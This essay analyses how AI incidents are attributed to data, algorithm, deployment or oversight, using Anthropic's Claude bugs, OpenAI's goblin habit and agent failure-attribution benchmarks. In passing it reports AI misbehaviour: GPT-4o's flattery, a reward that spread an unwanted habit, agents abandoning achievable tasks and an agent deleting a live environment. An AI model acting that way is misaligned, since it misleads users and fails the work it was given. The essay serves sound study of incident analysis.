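Anthropic's three bugs in 2025 each produced different symptoms on different hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as writing that the resulting mix of complaints "didn't point to any single cause". "Claude got worse in August" had no single cause because it covered three failures. Once engineers had separated them, the cause of each was clearer.

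The clearest example is the bug that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On August 25 Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for AI. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that should almost never appear. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2. McAllister notes that the bug did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms, which makes it hard to attribute the bug to the models or their training data. On this account, all five conditions hold and the label is "deployment".

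It is harder to name a single cause for the bug that engineers could not reproduce on Sonnet 4. In December 2024 they had added a workaround because Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The cause therefore depends on the comparison. It was the removal if we compare the software with how it ran the day before, and the approximate method if we compare it with software that works correctly. Anthropic later replaced that method with an exact one.

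This fault also came and went depending on things that should have been irrelevant, such as whether a debugging tool was running. The claim that the exact method removes the fault is stable, but a claim about why one particular answer went wrong would not have been, because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The labels overlap here as well. Choosing tokens is part of running the model, which suggests "deployment", but a method for choosing tokens is also an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The earlier study of inference failures avoided this problem with a separate category for the inference engine.

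Oversight partly determined how long the trouble lasted. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Looser rules might have allowed an earlier diagnosis, but whether the strict ones count as a failure of oversight depends on how much one values the privacy they protect.

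### Claude Code in 2026

The next spring, users complained for weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traced the complaints to three separate changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Users found the program less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. Anyone could have changed the setting back, but most people left it alone. Anthropic could have described this as the users' choice, but it called its own decision "the wrong tradeoff". That implies a norm that whoever sets a default is responsible for how it affects people who keep it.

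On March 26 Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If someone had been away for more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once. A bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The contrast here is between what the design specified and what the code did, and correcting the code removed the fault. Human reviews, automated reviews and several kinds of test had missed the bug, so "oversight" also passes the but-for test, as it usually does.

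Anthropic gave the faulty code to two of its models to see whether either would have caught the bug. Opus 4.7 found it when given the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is direct evidence of what a specific reviewer would have done, whereas most claims about missing reviews are guesswork. It also weakens the case for blaming oversight at the time, because Anthropic did not release Opus 4.7 until April 16, three weeks after the bug.

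On the same day, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling Claude to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic wrote that the new line had hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". The line may not have been harmful by itself, but the other changes were also in the prompt, so they all fall under "deployment".

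The conditions give the following results, assuming that the companies' accounts are accurate.

| Failure | Comparison | Conditions that hold | Conditions that fail or remain open | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Previous version | Contrast | Removal by one change, rivals and stability unknown; labels overlap | None |
| Grok's posts | Grok before the update | Contrast, removal, one label | Nobody has ruled out the model as a rival; stability unknown | Deployment, for the timing |
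| Claude's stray characters | Platforms without the misconfiguration | All five | None | Deployment |
| Claude's dropped tokens | Code before the rewrite | Contrast, removal | Unstable for single answers; labels overlap | Deployment or algorithm |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | The intended design | All but one | Oversight is a rival if the reviews should have caught it | Deployment, if it includes product code |
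| Claude Code's word limits | Earlier prompt | Contrast, no rival label, one label | Removal of that line alone may not be enough; stability unknown | Deployment |

"Deployment" is so common here partly because these failures began with changes that a company could undo. The companies also have an interest in which cause is named. xAI and Anthropic both located the fault outside the language model, their main product. Their explanations may still be right, and the fact that some platforms were unaffected is good evidence for Anthropic's account of the stray characters. But OpenAI blamed its own training and its decision to launch.

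### Data or algorithm?

Biased models are harder to diagnose because there is often no earlier, unbiased version to go back to. In June 2020 this led to a public argument between Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, over a program that turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man. LeCun wrote on Twitter that the program made everyone look white because its training photographs mostly showed white people, and that exactly the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Gebru replied that one can't reduce the harms of machine learning to biased datasets.

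LeCun's comparison keeps the algorithm fixed and changes the photographs. It is probably right, and if so the data passes the but-for test. But a different algorithm might also have done better with the same photographs, so the comparison doesn't establish that data is the only answer. LeCun was explaining why the faces came out white, while Gebru was talking about the wider harm a biased system does, which depends on who builds it, who decides to use it and whom they use it on. Both could be right about what they were explaining, but "data" would then be an incomplete label for the harm.

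In a 2021 essay, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, argued that design choices can make a model more or less biased even if the data stays the same. For example, engineers can compress a network by removing many of its internal connections so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Average accuracy may hardly change, but the errors can fall disproportionately on groups that are rare in the training data.

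Compression and the shortage of examples interact. If every group had plenty of examples, compression would presumably do less damage to rare groups, and without compression the shortage would matter less. Hooker's argument therefore refutes the claim that bias is only a data problem, but it doesn't show that bias is an algorithm problem instead. The argument also has a practical side, because developers often can't repair the data completely. They would need to know and record every characteristic that might matter, so they may have to change the algorithm even where poor data is a cause.

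In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that hospitals in the United States used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care and used it as a measure of need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

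The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 percent. It is therefore fairly clear that the developers chose the wrong thing to predict, but not whether to label the cause "data" or "algorithm". The target is a column in the training data whose figures reflected unequal treatment, which supports "data", but it is also what the developers told the algorithm to predict, which supports "algorithm". Another experiment would not settle the label, because both descriptions refer to the same decision. Recording the cause as "choice of target" would avoid the problem.

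### Tracing behaviour back to training

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows what tracing a much less serious habit to training can involve. The company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1.

Investigators later found that a personality option called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored training outputs with creature words higher than outputs without them. As mentions of goblins became more common in responses with the Nerdy instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. Some of the models' outputs then became examples for further training, and the examples for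 GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins.

Three labels partly fit this incident: the reward was part of the training method ("algorithm"), the goblin-filled examples were data, and offering the Nerdy personality was a deployment decision. (Goblins became rarer in one version of GPT-5.4 when OpenAI retired the personality.) "Algorithm" is the best answer to where the habit came from, since the reward apparently put the goblins into the examples. "Data" is a serious candidate for why GPT-5.5 had the habit even though it never launched with the Nerdy option. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the examples, but it reported no experiment that did only one of these, so the size of each effect is unknown.

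Researchers have general methods for tracing an output to particular training examples. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, a statistical tool, to modern machine learning. They estimate, without retraining the model, how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that influence was usually spread over many training passages. Such a method can support the label "data" by identifying the passages that influenced the output. It can't show whether the data or the algorithm was the cause, because it treats the training method as fixed.

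Chance can matter as well. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model on the same task and data, varying only these choices. All the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test. The researchers then checked whether the copies understood that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on sentences like these ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

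If one of the worst copies had caused an incident and somebody asked why it failed when a better copy would not have, the answer would be the seed, which none of the four labels covers. The answer could not be "data" or "algorithm", because both copies had the same data and algorithm.

A developer can still learn about the data's role in a failure by training many copies. Suppose 60 of 100 copies, each trained with a different seed, fail with the old data, and only 5 fail with better data and the same seeds. At most 5 of the 60 would then have failed with the better data too, so the old data was a but-for cause of the failure in at least 55 of them, or about 92 percent. The seed also mattered, since the other 40 seeds gave working copies even with the old data.

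## Whether analysts agree on the cause, and whether rerunning the system can settle it

Most of the conditions for a determinate label concern what would have happened if something had been different. To find out, investigators can have several people read the same record independently and see whether they name the same cause. They can also use replay, which means restoring the system to an earlier state, changing one thing and running it again. Researchers have tried both methods on failed runs of AI agents. Agent runs suit both methods because each leaves a log of numbered steps and usually ends in a clear success or failure.

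### The decisive step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs by groups of AI agents, each labeled with the agent and step that caused the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the definition behind these labels. A run τ has steps 1 to L, and Z(τ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. For any step i, τ(i) is the run that results if someone corrects the agent's action at that step, leaves the earlier steps as they were and lets the rest of the run unfold from there.

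- Step i is a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i)) = 0.
- The decisive step is the smallest i that meets this condition.

A decisive error is a but-for cause, meaning that the run would have succeeded without it. If several steps qualify, the earliest gets the label as a tie-break. For example, if an agent misreads a request at step 3 and issues the wrong refund at step 20, correcting either step might save the run, and the label goes to step 3. Like the coding rules for death certificates, the tie-break gives a single answer without showing that the earlier step was more of a cause. If two errors were each enough to ruin the run, correcting only one wouldn't save it, so the run may have no decisive error.

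Which step is decisive depends on what counts as correcting it. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) defines a step as decisive if some alternative to it would have led to success. Taken literally, this would make step 1 decisive in many runs, because the agent could in principle have done the whole task correctly at that step. Annotators avoid this result by considering only steps that were mistakes, so they need a standard for what the agent should have done.

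In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead define the decisive step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. In their example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch such errors misses it. They blame the verifier's step, because the run was still recoverable until then. Under Who&When's rule, the invented fact would be decisive, since correcting it would also have saved the run. An editor using the four labels might therefore enter "oversight" under Chen and colleagues' rule and "algorithm" under Who&When's, although nobody disputes what happened.

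### How far annotators agree

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines how experts explain failures when no rule forces them to give one answer. Three people, each with at least five years of experience in AI, reviewed 289 logs. They marked every step that they thought had led to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, 27.8 percent by exactly two, and 56.1 percent by one.

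Many of these disagreements were about the right strategy. In one example, two analysts compare the same log with different ideal runs. One expects the agent to search the web first and faults it for writing code, while the other thinks writing code first is fine and faults a later step.

Two other teams asked for a single step and reported much better agreement.

| Study | Failed runs | What annotators had to do | Agreement before discussion |
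|---|---|---|---|
| In and colleagues | 289 | Mark any number of steps, with no guidance on strategy | Pairs differed in up to about 60% of cases |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | Name one agent and one step, the earliest at which failure was inevitable | Krippendorff's alpha 0.72 for agents, 0.64 for steps |
| Wang and colleagues | 102 | Name the earliest decisive step, using a shared written guideline | Cohen's kappa 0.78 |

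These numbers are on different scales. The 60 percent is raw disagreement, apparently as a share of the steps that at least one expert marked. When only one or two of the three experts mark a step, two of the three possible pairs disagree about it, so the figures above imply that pairs differed on about 56 percent of marked steps on average. Including unmarked steps would make the rate much lower. In a run of 33 steps with six marked, the same disagreement would affect only about 10 percent of all steps.

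Cohen's kappa, by contrast, allows for agreement by chance. It is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example with two graders and 100 items. They both pass 85 items, both fail 5 and split on 10, so they agree 90 percent of the time. But each grader passes 90 items, and two graders who passed items at random at that rate would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle more than two annotators and missing labels. On both scales, 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

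Annotators who choose one step out of many rarely agree by chance. Wang and colleagues' runs average about 50 steps, so a kappa of 0.78 probably means that the two annotators chose different steps in just over 20 percent of runs, even with a shared guideline.

### Whether the instructions explain the difference

Wang and colleagues did several things that would raise agreement. Their annotators and a third expert wrote the guideline together, and under it annotators marked an error only once the agent had settled on a flawed direction, not while it was exploring a bad idea. The researchers also removed runs with ambiguous task descriptions and runs that failed tests of requirements missing from the task description. They then kept only runs that failed exactly one test, because multiple failed tests could reflect separate mistakes. This filter cut the collection from 364 runs to 102. The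 kappa of 0.78 therefore measures agreement on the failures most likely to have a single origin, and agreement on the other 262 might well have been lower.

Chen and colleagues' figures are harder to interpret. The researchers write in their appendix that the three annotators divided the runs evenly in the first round, but they don't say how many runs more than one person labelled independently. They also estimate that at least 21 percent of the runs in Who&When can't be reliably diagnosed from its logs, because the logs record what agents produced but omit much of what those agents were given.

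A good test would give the same runs to two groups of annotators with different instructions. None of these three studies did that. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) came closer, but it used a language model instead of annotators. The step the model picked as decisive matched the reference label in 41 percent of the failures in one set of customer-service runs and 5 percent in another. Naagarajan and Streif then told the model that when an agent gives up, the decisive step is the one where it gives up. The match rates rose to 85 and 31 percent, so much of what had looked like poor diagnosis came from a different definition of the decisive step.

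Accident investigators have a longer record of testing their own categories. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which builds on Reason's Swiss cheese model, sorts human contributions to accidents into levels from unsafe acts up to organisational influences. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement between coders, and that agreement was better when coders had more training. Wiegmann and Shappell developed HFACS, so they are not neutral judges of it. Olsen and Shorrock (2010), in *Evaluation of the HFACS-ADF safety classification system*, found that a version used by the Australian Defence Force was unreliable when air traffic controllers applied it to incident reports.

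In the studies of AI incidents in inference services and compound systems, coders agreed well, but they worked from engineering material and had rules for choosing one category. Annotators of public incident databases often have only news reports, and the GMF taxonomy's confidence markers don't show whether a second annotator would choose the same label.

Analysts can agree on a cause and still be wrong. When they disagree, there may still be a fact to find, since one of them may have read the log more carefully. Rerunning the system is attractive because it tests the causal claim directly.

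### Labels that follow a convention

Naagarajan and Streif showed how far a label can drift from anything a replay would confirm. They studied agents that serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and compared diagnostic methods with a rule that always names the last step of the run. The rule reads nothing, yet it was right in 96 percent of failures on a set of retail tasks, and in 88 and 67 percent on two sets of airline tasks. (It does much worse on Who&When, where it is right in 12 percent of the runs by hand-built groups of agents.)

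This is because most of these agents failed by stopping too early, handing the customer over to a human while the task was still achievable. No action had made success impossible, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end.

Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to count the failures that had a point of no return. They worked out the database state that the correct actions would produce, then looked for the agent's earliest change after which those actions could no longer produce it. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11 percent, contained such a change. When they scored only failures of this kind, the accuracy of always naming the last step fell to near chance.

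The share varied widely with the task. For one model it was 2 percent on the retail tasks and 36 percent on the airline tasks, and for another model it was 87 percent on a set of telecom tasks. A researcher who compared "decisive steps" across these collections would mostly be comparing how often agents give up with how often they do something irreversible.

The 89 percent of failures in these figures may still have had a cause. Naagarajan and Streif, like Chen and colleagues, were looking for the point at which success became impossible. An agent that gives up never passes such a point, but giving up still caused the failure if the agent would have finished the task by continuing. Under Who&When's rule, giving up could be a decisive error.

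### Replay with a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test in which a diagnosis earns credit only if acting on it makes the agent succeed. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online retailer, such as paying refunds and correcting stock records. A language model reads a complete failed run, knowing that it failed but not why. The test then has four stages:

1. The model names one step and one action to replace what the agent did there.
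2. The program restores the retailer's systems to their state just before that step. To do so, it repeats every earlier action and checks that each result matches the original exactly.
3. The program carries out the new action, and the same agent continues by itself. This happens five times, because the agent may behave differently each time.
4. As a placebo, the program repeats the agent's *original* action at the same step, and the agent again continues five times.

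The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one. Rerunning the original action serves as a placebo, which is needed because agents sometimes succeed on a second try without any help. When the program picked a step at random and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without a placebo, an analyst would have credited those successes to the diagnosis.

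The study tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 63. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were five failures that no model repaired, and some of these may have involved several independent mistakes.

The models often disagreed about where to intervene. On average, two models chose the same step for 62 percent of the failures. When one model was asked the same questions twice, it chose the same step 74 percent of the time. A company that asks a model for the single cause of a failure may therefore get a different answer if it asks again.

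One failed run shows what replay adds to this disagreement. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its run of 44 steps failed because the email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The diagnoses included these:

| Step | New action | Successes with new action | Successes with original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
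| 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
| 43 | Send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

The replay rules out the diagnosis at step 42. The original refund was apparently fine, and an agent that restarted there often went on to write an adequate email. Changing the refund made things worse. But replay doesn't show whether step 34 or step 43 was the cause, since correcting either one could rescue the run.

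### An effective repair is not always the earliest cause

Canale and Soulis warn that a failed run can sometimes be repaired at more than one step. If an agent skipped the refund policy at step 5 and paid the wrong amount at step 40, making the agent read the policy or pay the right amount could repair the run. Their score accepts either repair, and they recommend separate labels for anyone who wants to study why agents fail.

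Finding the earliest decisive step by replay would take far more work. The runs in their test average 66 steps, so trying one replacement at each step, with five continuations and five placebos, would take 660 continuations for a single failure. Even then, an unsuccessful replacement wouldn't prove that the step was harmless, because a better replacement might have worked.

The definition also assumes that a corrected run either succeeds or fails, but real agents succeed on some reruns and fail on others. In the email example, someone who requires a repair to work at least half the time would accept step 34 as decisive, while someone who requires 80 percent would reject that repair and accept step 43. Five continuations are too few to show whether a repair meets either threshold, since three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 percent.

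Wang and colleagues checked their labels by replay too. They took 30 of their 102 runs at random, corrected the step the annotators had chosen, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the annotators had found places where a correction works, but they describe no placebo, so some of the agents might have succeeded without the correction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't prove the chosen step was the only cause. It also doesn't rule out that an earlier correction would have worked.

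Chen and colleagues used replay to help a model diagnose failures, which modestly raised the share of steps that matched the experts' labels, from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. They looked at only the three steps after each correction, partly because many failures came from the design of the whole system, and correcting one step often did not save those runs.

Replay also works poorly for rare failures. Canale and Soulis kept only runs that failed again when the agent retried the task and that seldom succeeded under the placebo. This was necessary because a repair can't improve the outcome if the failure disappears by itself. But many incidents that reach the news may be flukes. If an agent deletes a live environment once in 200 attempts at the same job, restoring the system and letting the agent choose again would almost always end well, whatever the investigator changed. The investigator could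 still replace the deletion with a smaller change, but could learn little from a few reruns about why the agent chose to delete.

### Whether the replay is the same run

A replay is informative only if the restored system matches the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that the two can differ even when every check passes. They saved snapshots at 24 points in a test environment whose tools fail at random, then continued each run from its snapshot with a fixed sequence of correct actions, so no language model was involved.

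The restored copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5 percent of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots omitted the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Every copy started from the same wrong position, so they all diverged from the original run in the same way. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, all the differences disappeared.

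This experiment shows that an investigator who reruns an incident five times and gets the same result each time still needs to compare the copies with the original run. It is unclear how much differences between the copies and the original matter in practice. The final grade never differed between them, but nobody measured whether such differences would change what a language model did next.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested how many old failures they could reproduce. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, and reran the recorded code. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. The difference of 26 runs came mostly from the printed output, and it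 shrank to four when they compared only database changes and test results.

Two reconstructions of a run can match on every check and still differ. For one run, Liu and Lu made two reconstructions that had the same output, database contents and test result. When they sent both the same password-reset request, both gave the same reply but stored different data, because their random-number generators were in different states. In a related test, one reconstruction accepted an old login token and the other rejected it, so a proposed repair that relied on that token could work in one and fail in the other.

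How exact a replay has to be depends on the causal claim, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two standards. Testing whether a particular run would have succeeded with some change requires the same random draws as the original, except those the change affects. Testing whether similar runs usually succeed after the change only requires restored runs to behave like live ones on average. This resembles the distinction between an actual cause and a general tendency. ReplayRCA's score meets only the second standard, because the agent makes fresh random choices in every continuation. Exact replay may be unavailable for models that run on another company's servers, because the customer can't control the model's random choices.

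### Changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately

Replay can also test broader causes than a single step. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a food-delivery company's customer-service agent by training it on its own confirmed failures. To keep the model from learning to work around a broken tool or a badly written policy, the system first sorts each failure by cause: the model's behaviour, its instructions, its tools and surrounding software, the infrastructure, or an error by the inspectors who reported the failure. It trains the model only on failures of the model's behaviour, and people repair the other parts directly.

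Where feasible, CARE replays the failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If this doesn't isolate a cause, the case keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". Jiang and colleagues warn against blaming a policy just because it changed shortly before the failure.

For a failure that might come from the model or its instructions, one could read the results like this:

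| What makes the failure disappear | Reading |
|---|---|
| Changing the model, but not changing the instructions | The model is the cause |
| Changing the instructions, but not changing the model | The instructions are the cause |
| Changing either one | Both were necessary |
| Changing both, but not either one alone | Each was enough |
| Neither change, alone or together | Something else, or unknown |

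Changing one part at a time can't distinguish the last two rows, so an investigator who stops there could record "unknown" for a failure with two sufficient causes. The combined label "multi-cause or unknown" reflects this limit, but it groups failures that one repair would prevent with failures that need two repairs.

The replacement also has to be a fair comparison. A much stronger model might guess what an ambiguous policy meant, which would make the old model look like the cause, but clarifying the policy instead would make the policy look like the cause. Rerunning the system can't establish how much ambiguity a model should be able to handle, so someone has to decide that.

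Over five rounds of training with CARE, the rate of confirmed faults fell from 6.42 to 1.97 percent. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether CARE sorts causes correctly. Jiang and colleagues' ablations compare ways of learning from the repairs, so they don't show what would have happened without the attributions or how often they were right.

### What replay can reach

An agent's step is the easiest thing to change in a rerun. The log records where the step happened, only one action has to be replaced, and each attempt takes about as much computing as finishing the run from there. Permissions, instructions and other settings are nearly as easy to change if the company saved them. If Amazon had kept a copy of the environment, the exact version of Kiro and everything Kiro had received, it could test in isolation whether narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion.

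Testing the effect of training data is much harder than testing a different answer at step 40, because investigators have to train a new model rather than change one action. Training costs far more than rerunning an agent, and investigators would need several copies of the model for each dataset to allow for chance, as in the example of the 100 seeds. This is practical for a small classifier, but even one additional training run may be too expensive for the largest language models, which leaves investigators with estimates from methods such as influence functions.

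Replay can test only some parts of oversight. If the reviewer is a program, an investigator can run it again on the same input, as Anthropic did when it gave the faulty Claude Code change to two of its models. In a group of agents, the verifier's decision can be replayed like any other step. Audita uses this to test whether an agent's failure to carry out a required check contributed to harm.

After an incident, human reviewers know how it ended and can't return to their earlier state. A company could instead slip the same dangerous request into the queues of reviewers who haven't heard about the incident, and count how many refuse it. If 18 out of 20 refused, that would be decent evidence that a review would have prevented the incident. But it would only describe how reviewers usually behave, and the colleague who was available that afternoon might have approved the request.

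Replaying an incident can show almost nothing about the role of the organisation around the system. Nobody can restore Amazon to the week before it set a usage target for Kiro, remove the target and see what its engineers do. Researchers could compare teams that had such targets with teams that did not, but the teams would differ in other ways, and the comparison would again show a tendency, not the cause of one outage. Similarly, engineers could feed the sensor data recorded in the Tempe crash to a corrected version of Uber's software, but they couldn't rerun the company with a better safety culture.

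This unevenness can bias a collection of incidents. A database that accepted only causes confirmed by a replay would mostly list agents' steps and faulty settings. It would rarely list "data" or "oversight", however often they contributed to harm.

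## How the choice of cause affects the lessons drawn

A database that rarely lists "oversight" can mislead people who use it to decide what to fix, even if every label names a real cause. The effect can be large. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents with two causes each, and removing either one would have prevented the incident. In 80 of them, one cause is a gap in oversight and the other is data (30 incidents), algorithm (20) or deployment (30). The remaining 20 combine data with algorithm (10), data with deployment (5) or algorithm with deployment (5).

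One editor labels each incident with the cause that comes first in a system's life cycle, which runs from data to algorithm, then deployment, then oversight. Another labels it with the last safeguard that failed or, if there was no gap in oversight, the later of the two causes.

| Label | Earliest cause | Last failed safeguard | Incidents that had this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 45 | 0 | 45 |
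| Algorithm | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Deployment | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Oversight | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Both editors name a but-for cause every time. But if a foundation divided its research budget according to the first editor's totals, it would spend nothing on oversight, although closing the oversight gaps would have prevented 80 of the 100 incidents. If it used the second editor's totals, it would spend nothing on data, although better data would have prevented 45. Each editor's rule gives a correct count for the category it ranks first but misses incidents in the category it ranks last.

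The totals can also lead readers to credit the wrong people for an improvement. Suppose better reviews close half of the oversight gaps that accompany each of the other causes, and so prevent 40 incidents the next year. In the first editor's totals, data falls from 45 to 30, algorithm from 25 to 15 and deployment from 30 to 15, while oversight stays at zero, so everyone except the reviewers would seem to have done better.

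Even the last column isn't enough to decide where to spend money, since some incidents are worse than others and some gaps are cheaper to close. The column also depends on the assumption that both causes were necessary. If either had been enough alone, closing the oversight gap would not have prevented any incidents. And a count of 80 for "oversight" may partly reflect the fact that editors can nearly always imagine a check that would have caught an error.

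Two incidents involving Anthropic's Claude are a small real example. In 2025 the company's evaluations did not detect the damage from several server bugs, and in 2026 its reviews and tests did not detect a bug that kept erasing Claude's reasoning. An editor who recorded the earliest cause of each incident would probably enter "deployment" both times, and the totals would not show that the company's checks had failed twice.

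Anthropic's engineers don't need the totals to see this, because they know what happened in each case. Regulators, insurers and researchers who see only the labels are most at risk of drawing the wrong lesson.

### Finding a cause that fits the remedy

People who investigate an accident themselves can also draw a narrow lesson, because their method affects which causes they find. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared eight investigation manuals. All eight were based on roughly the same assumption, that several factors combine along a path to the accident, and they generally covered human, technical, organisational and informational factors. The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect such assumptions, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix.

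This result concerns the search for causes, which comes before anyone selects one. An AI incident form with space for ten causes would still lead to a narrow lesson if it had no question about who had checked the system's output. The study examined manuals rather than accident rates, so it can't show that a different manual would have prevented more accidents.

*What you find is not always what you fix* (2010) reports on interviews with 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which somebody could already see a practical remedy, although in theory investigators find the causes first and then choose remedies. Flawed reasoning played a smaller part in this than pressures from the investigators' working conditions, which resembled the organisational factors that contribute to accidents.

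These interviews complicate the claim that the cause investigators name shapes the lessons they draw. If investigators name a cause because they already have a remedy for it, the cause and the remedy will match, but naming a different cause might not have led to a different remedy. For example, a hospital that can afford a training course but not new equipment may attribute an incident to a lack of training.

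### What hospitals do after a root cause analysis

Most studies that follow an investigation through to its remedies come from health care. After a serious event, many hospitals must carry out a root cause analysis, in which a small team establishes why the event happened and proposes changes. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes eight problems with this practice. Only the first is about the single cause. The name "root cause analysis" suggests that an event has one root cause, or very few, and so encourages a simple story. The others are poor investigations, political pressure, weak remedies, poor feedback to staff, the habit of studying each event separately, confusion about blame, and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed.

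In one case, a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation, and the hospital had to repeat the procedure. The investigators attributed the error to the presence of more than one lens in the operating room and a failed double check. The hospital responded with a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital chose and implanted a wrong lens.

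The investigators named more than one cause, so a single label can't explain the failure. The hospital responded mostly by asking people to be more careful. One of the causes the investigators named was the presence of a second lens in the room, but the plan, as Peerally and colleagues summarise it, included nothing to keep a second lens out.

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed all 302 root cause analyses that a large American teaching hospital carried out from 2001 to 2008 after events it had to report to the state. The hospital's teams proposed 499 remedies across 106 of these analyses. (The abstract gives the total as 731, but its average of 4.7 per analysis fits 499.) The most common remedies were training (20 percent), process changes (19.6 percent) and reminders of existing policy (15.2 percent). Surgeons kept leaving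 objects inside patients throughout the period, although the hospital analysed every case.

In one of those cases, a surgical sponge was left inside a patient. The team concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence" and that human error was a factor. Its remedy was to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. Here the choice of cause plausibly did narrow the lesson, because once the team had approved the policy and blamed human error, it could do little except remind staff of the policy.

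The hospital's teams also had to give each case one of four verdicts, including "standard of care not met, attributable to systems" and "standard of care not met, attributable to individual practitioner". Kellogg and colleagues analysed the remedies by type rather than by verdict. Comparing the remedies under those two verdicts would have been a fairly direct test of whether the label affects the remedies.

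### Several causes, weak remedies

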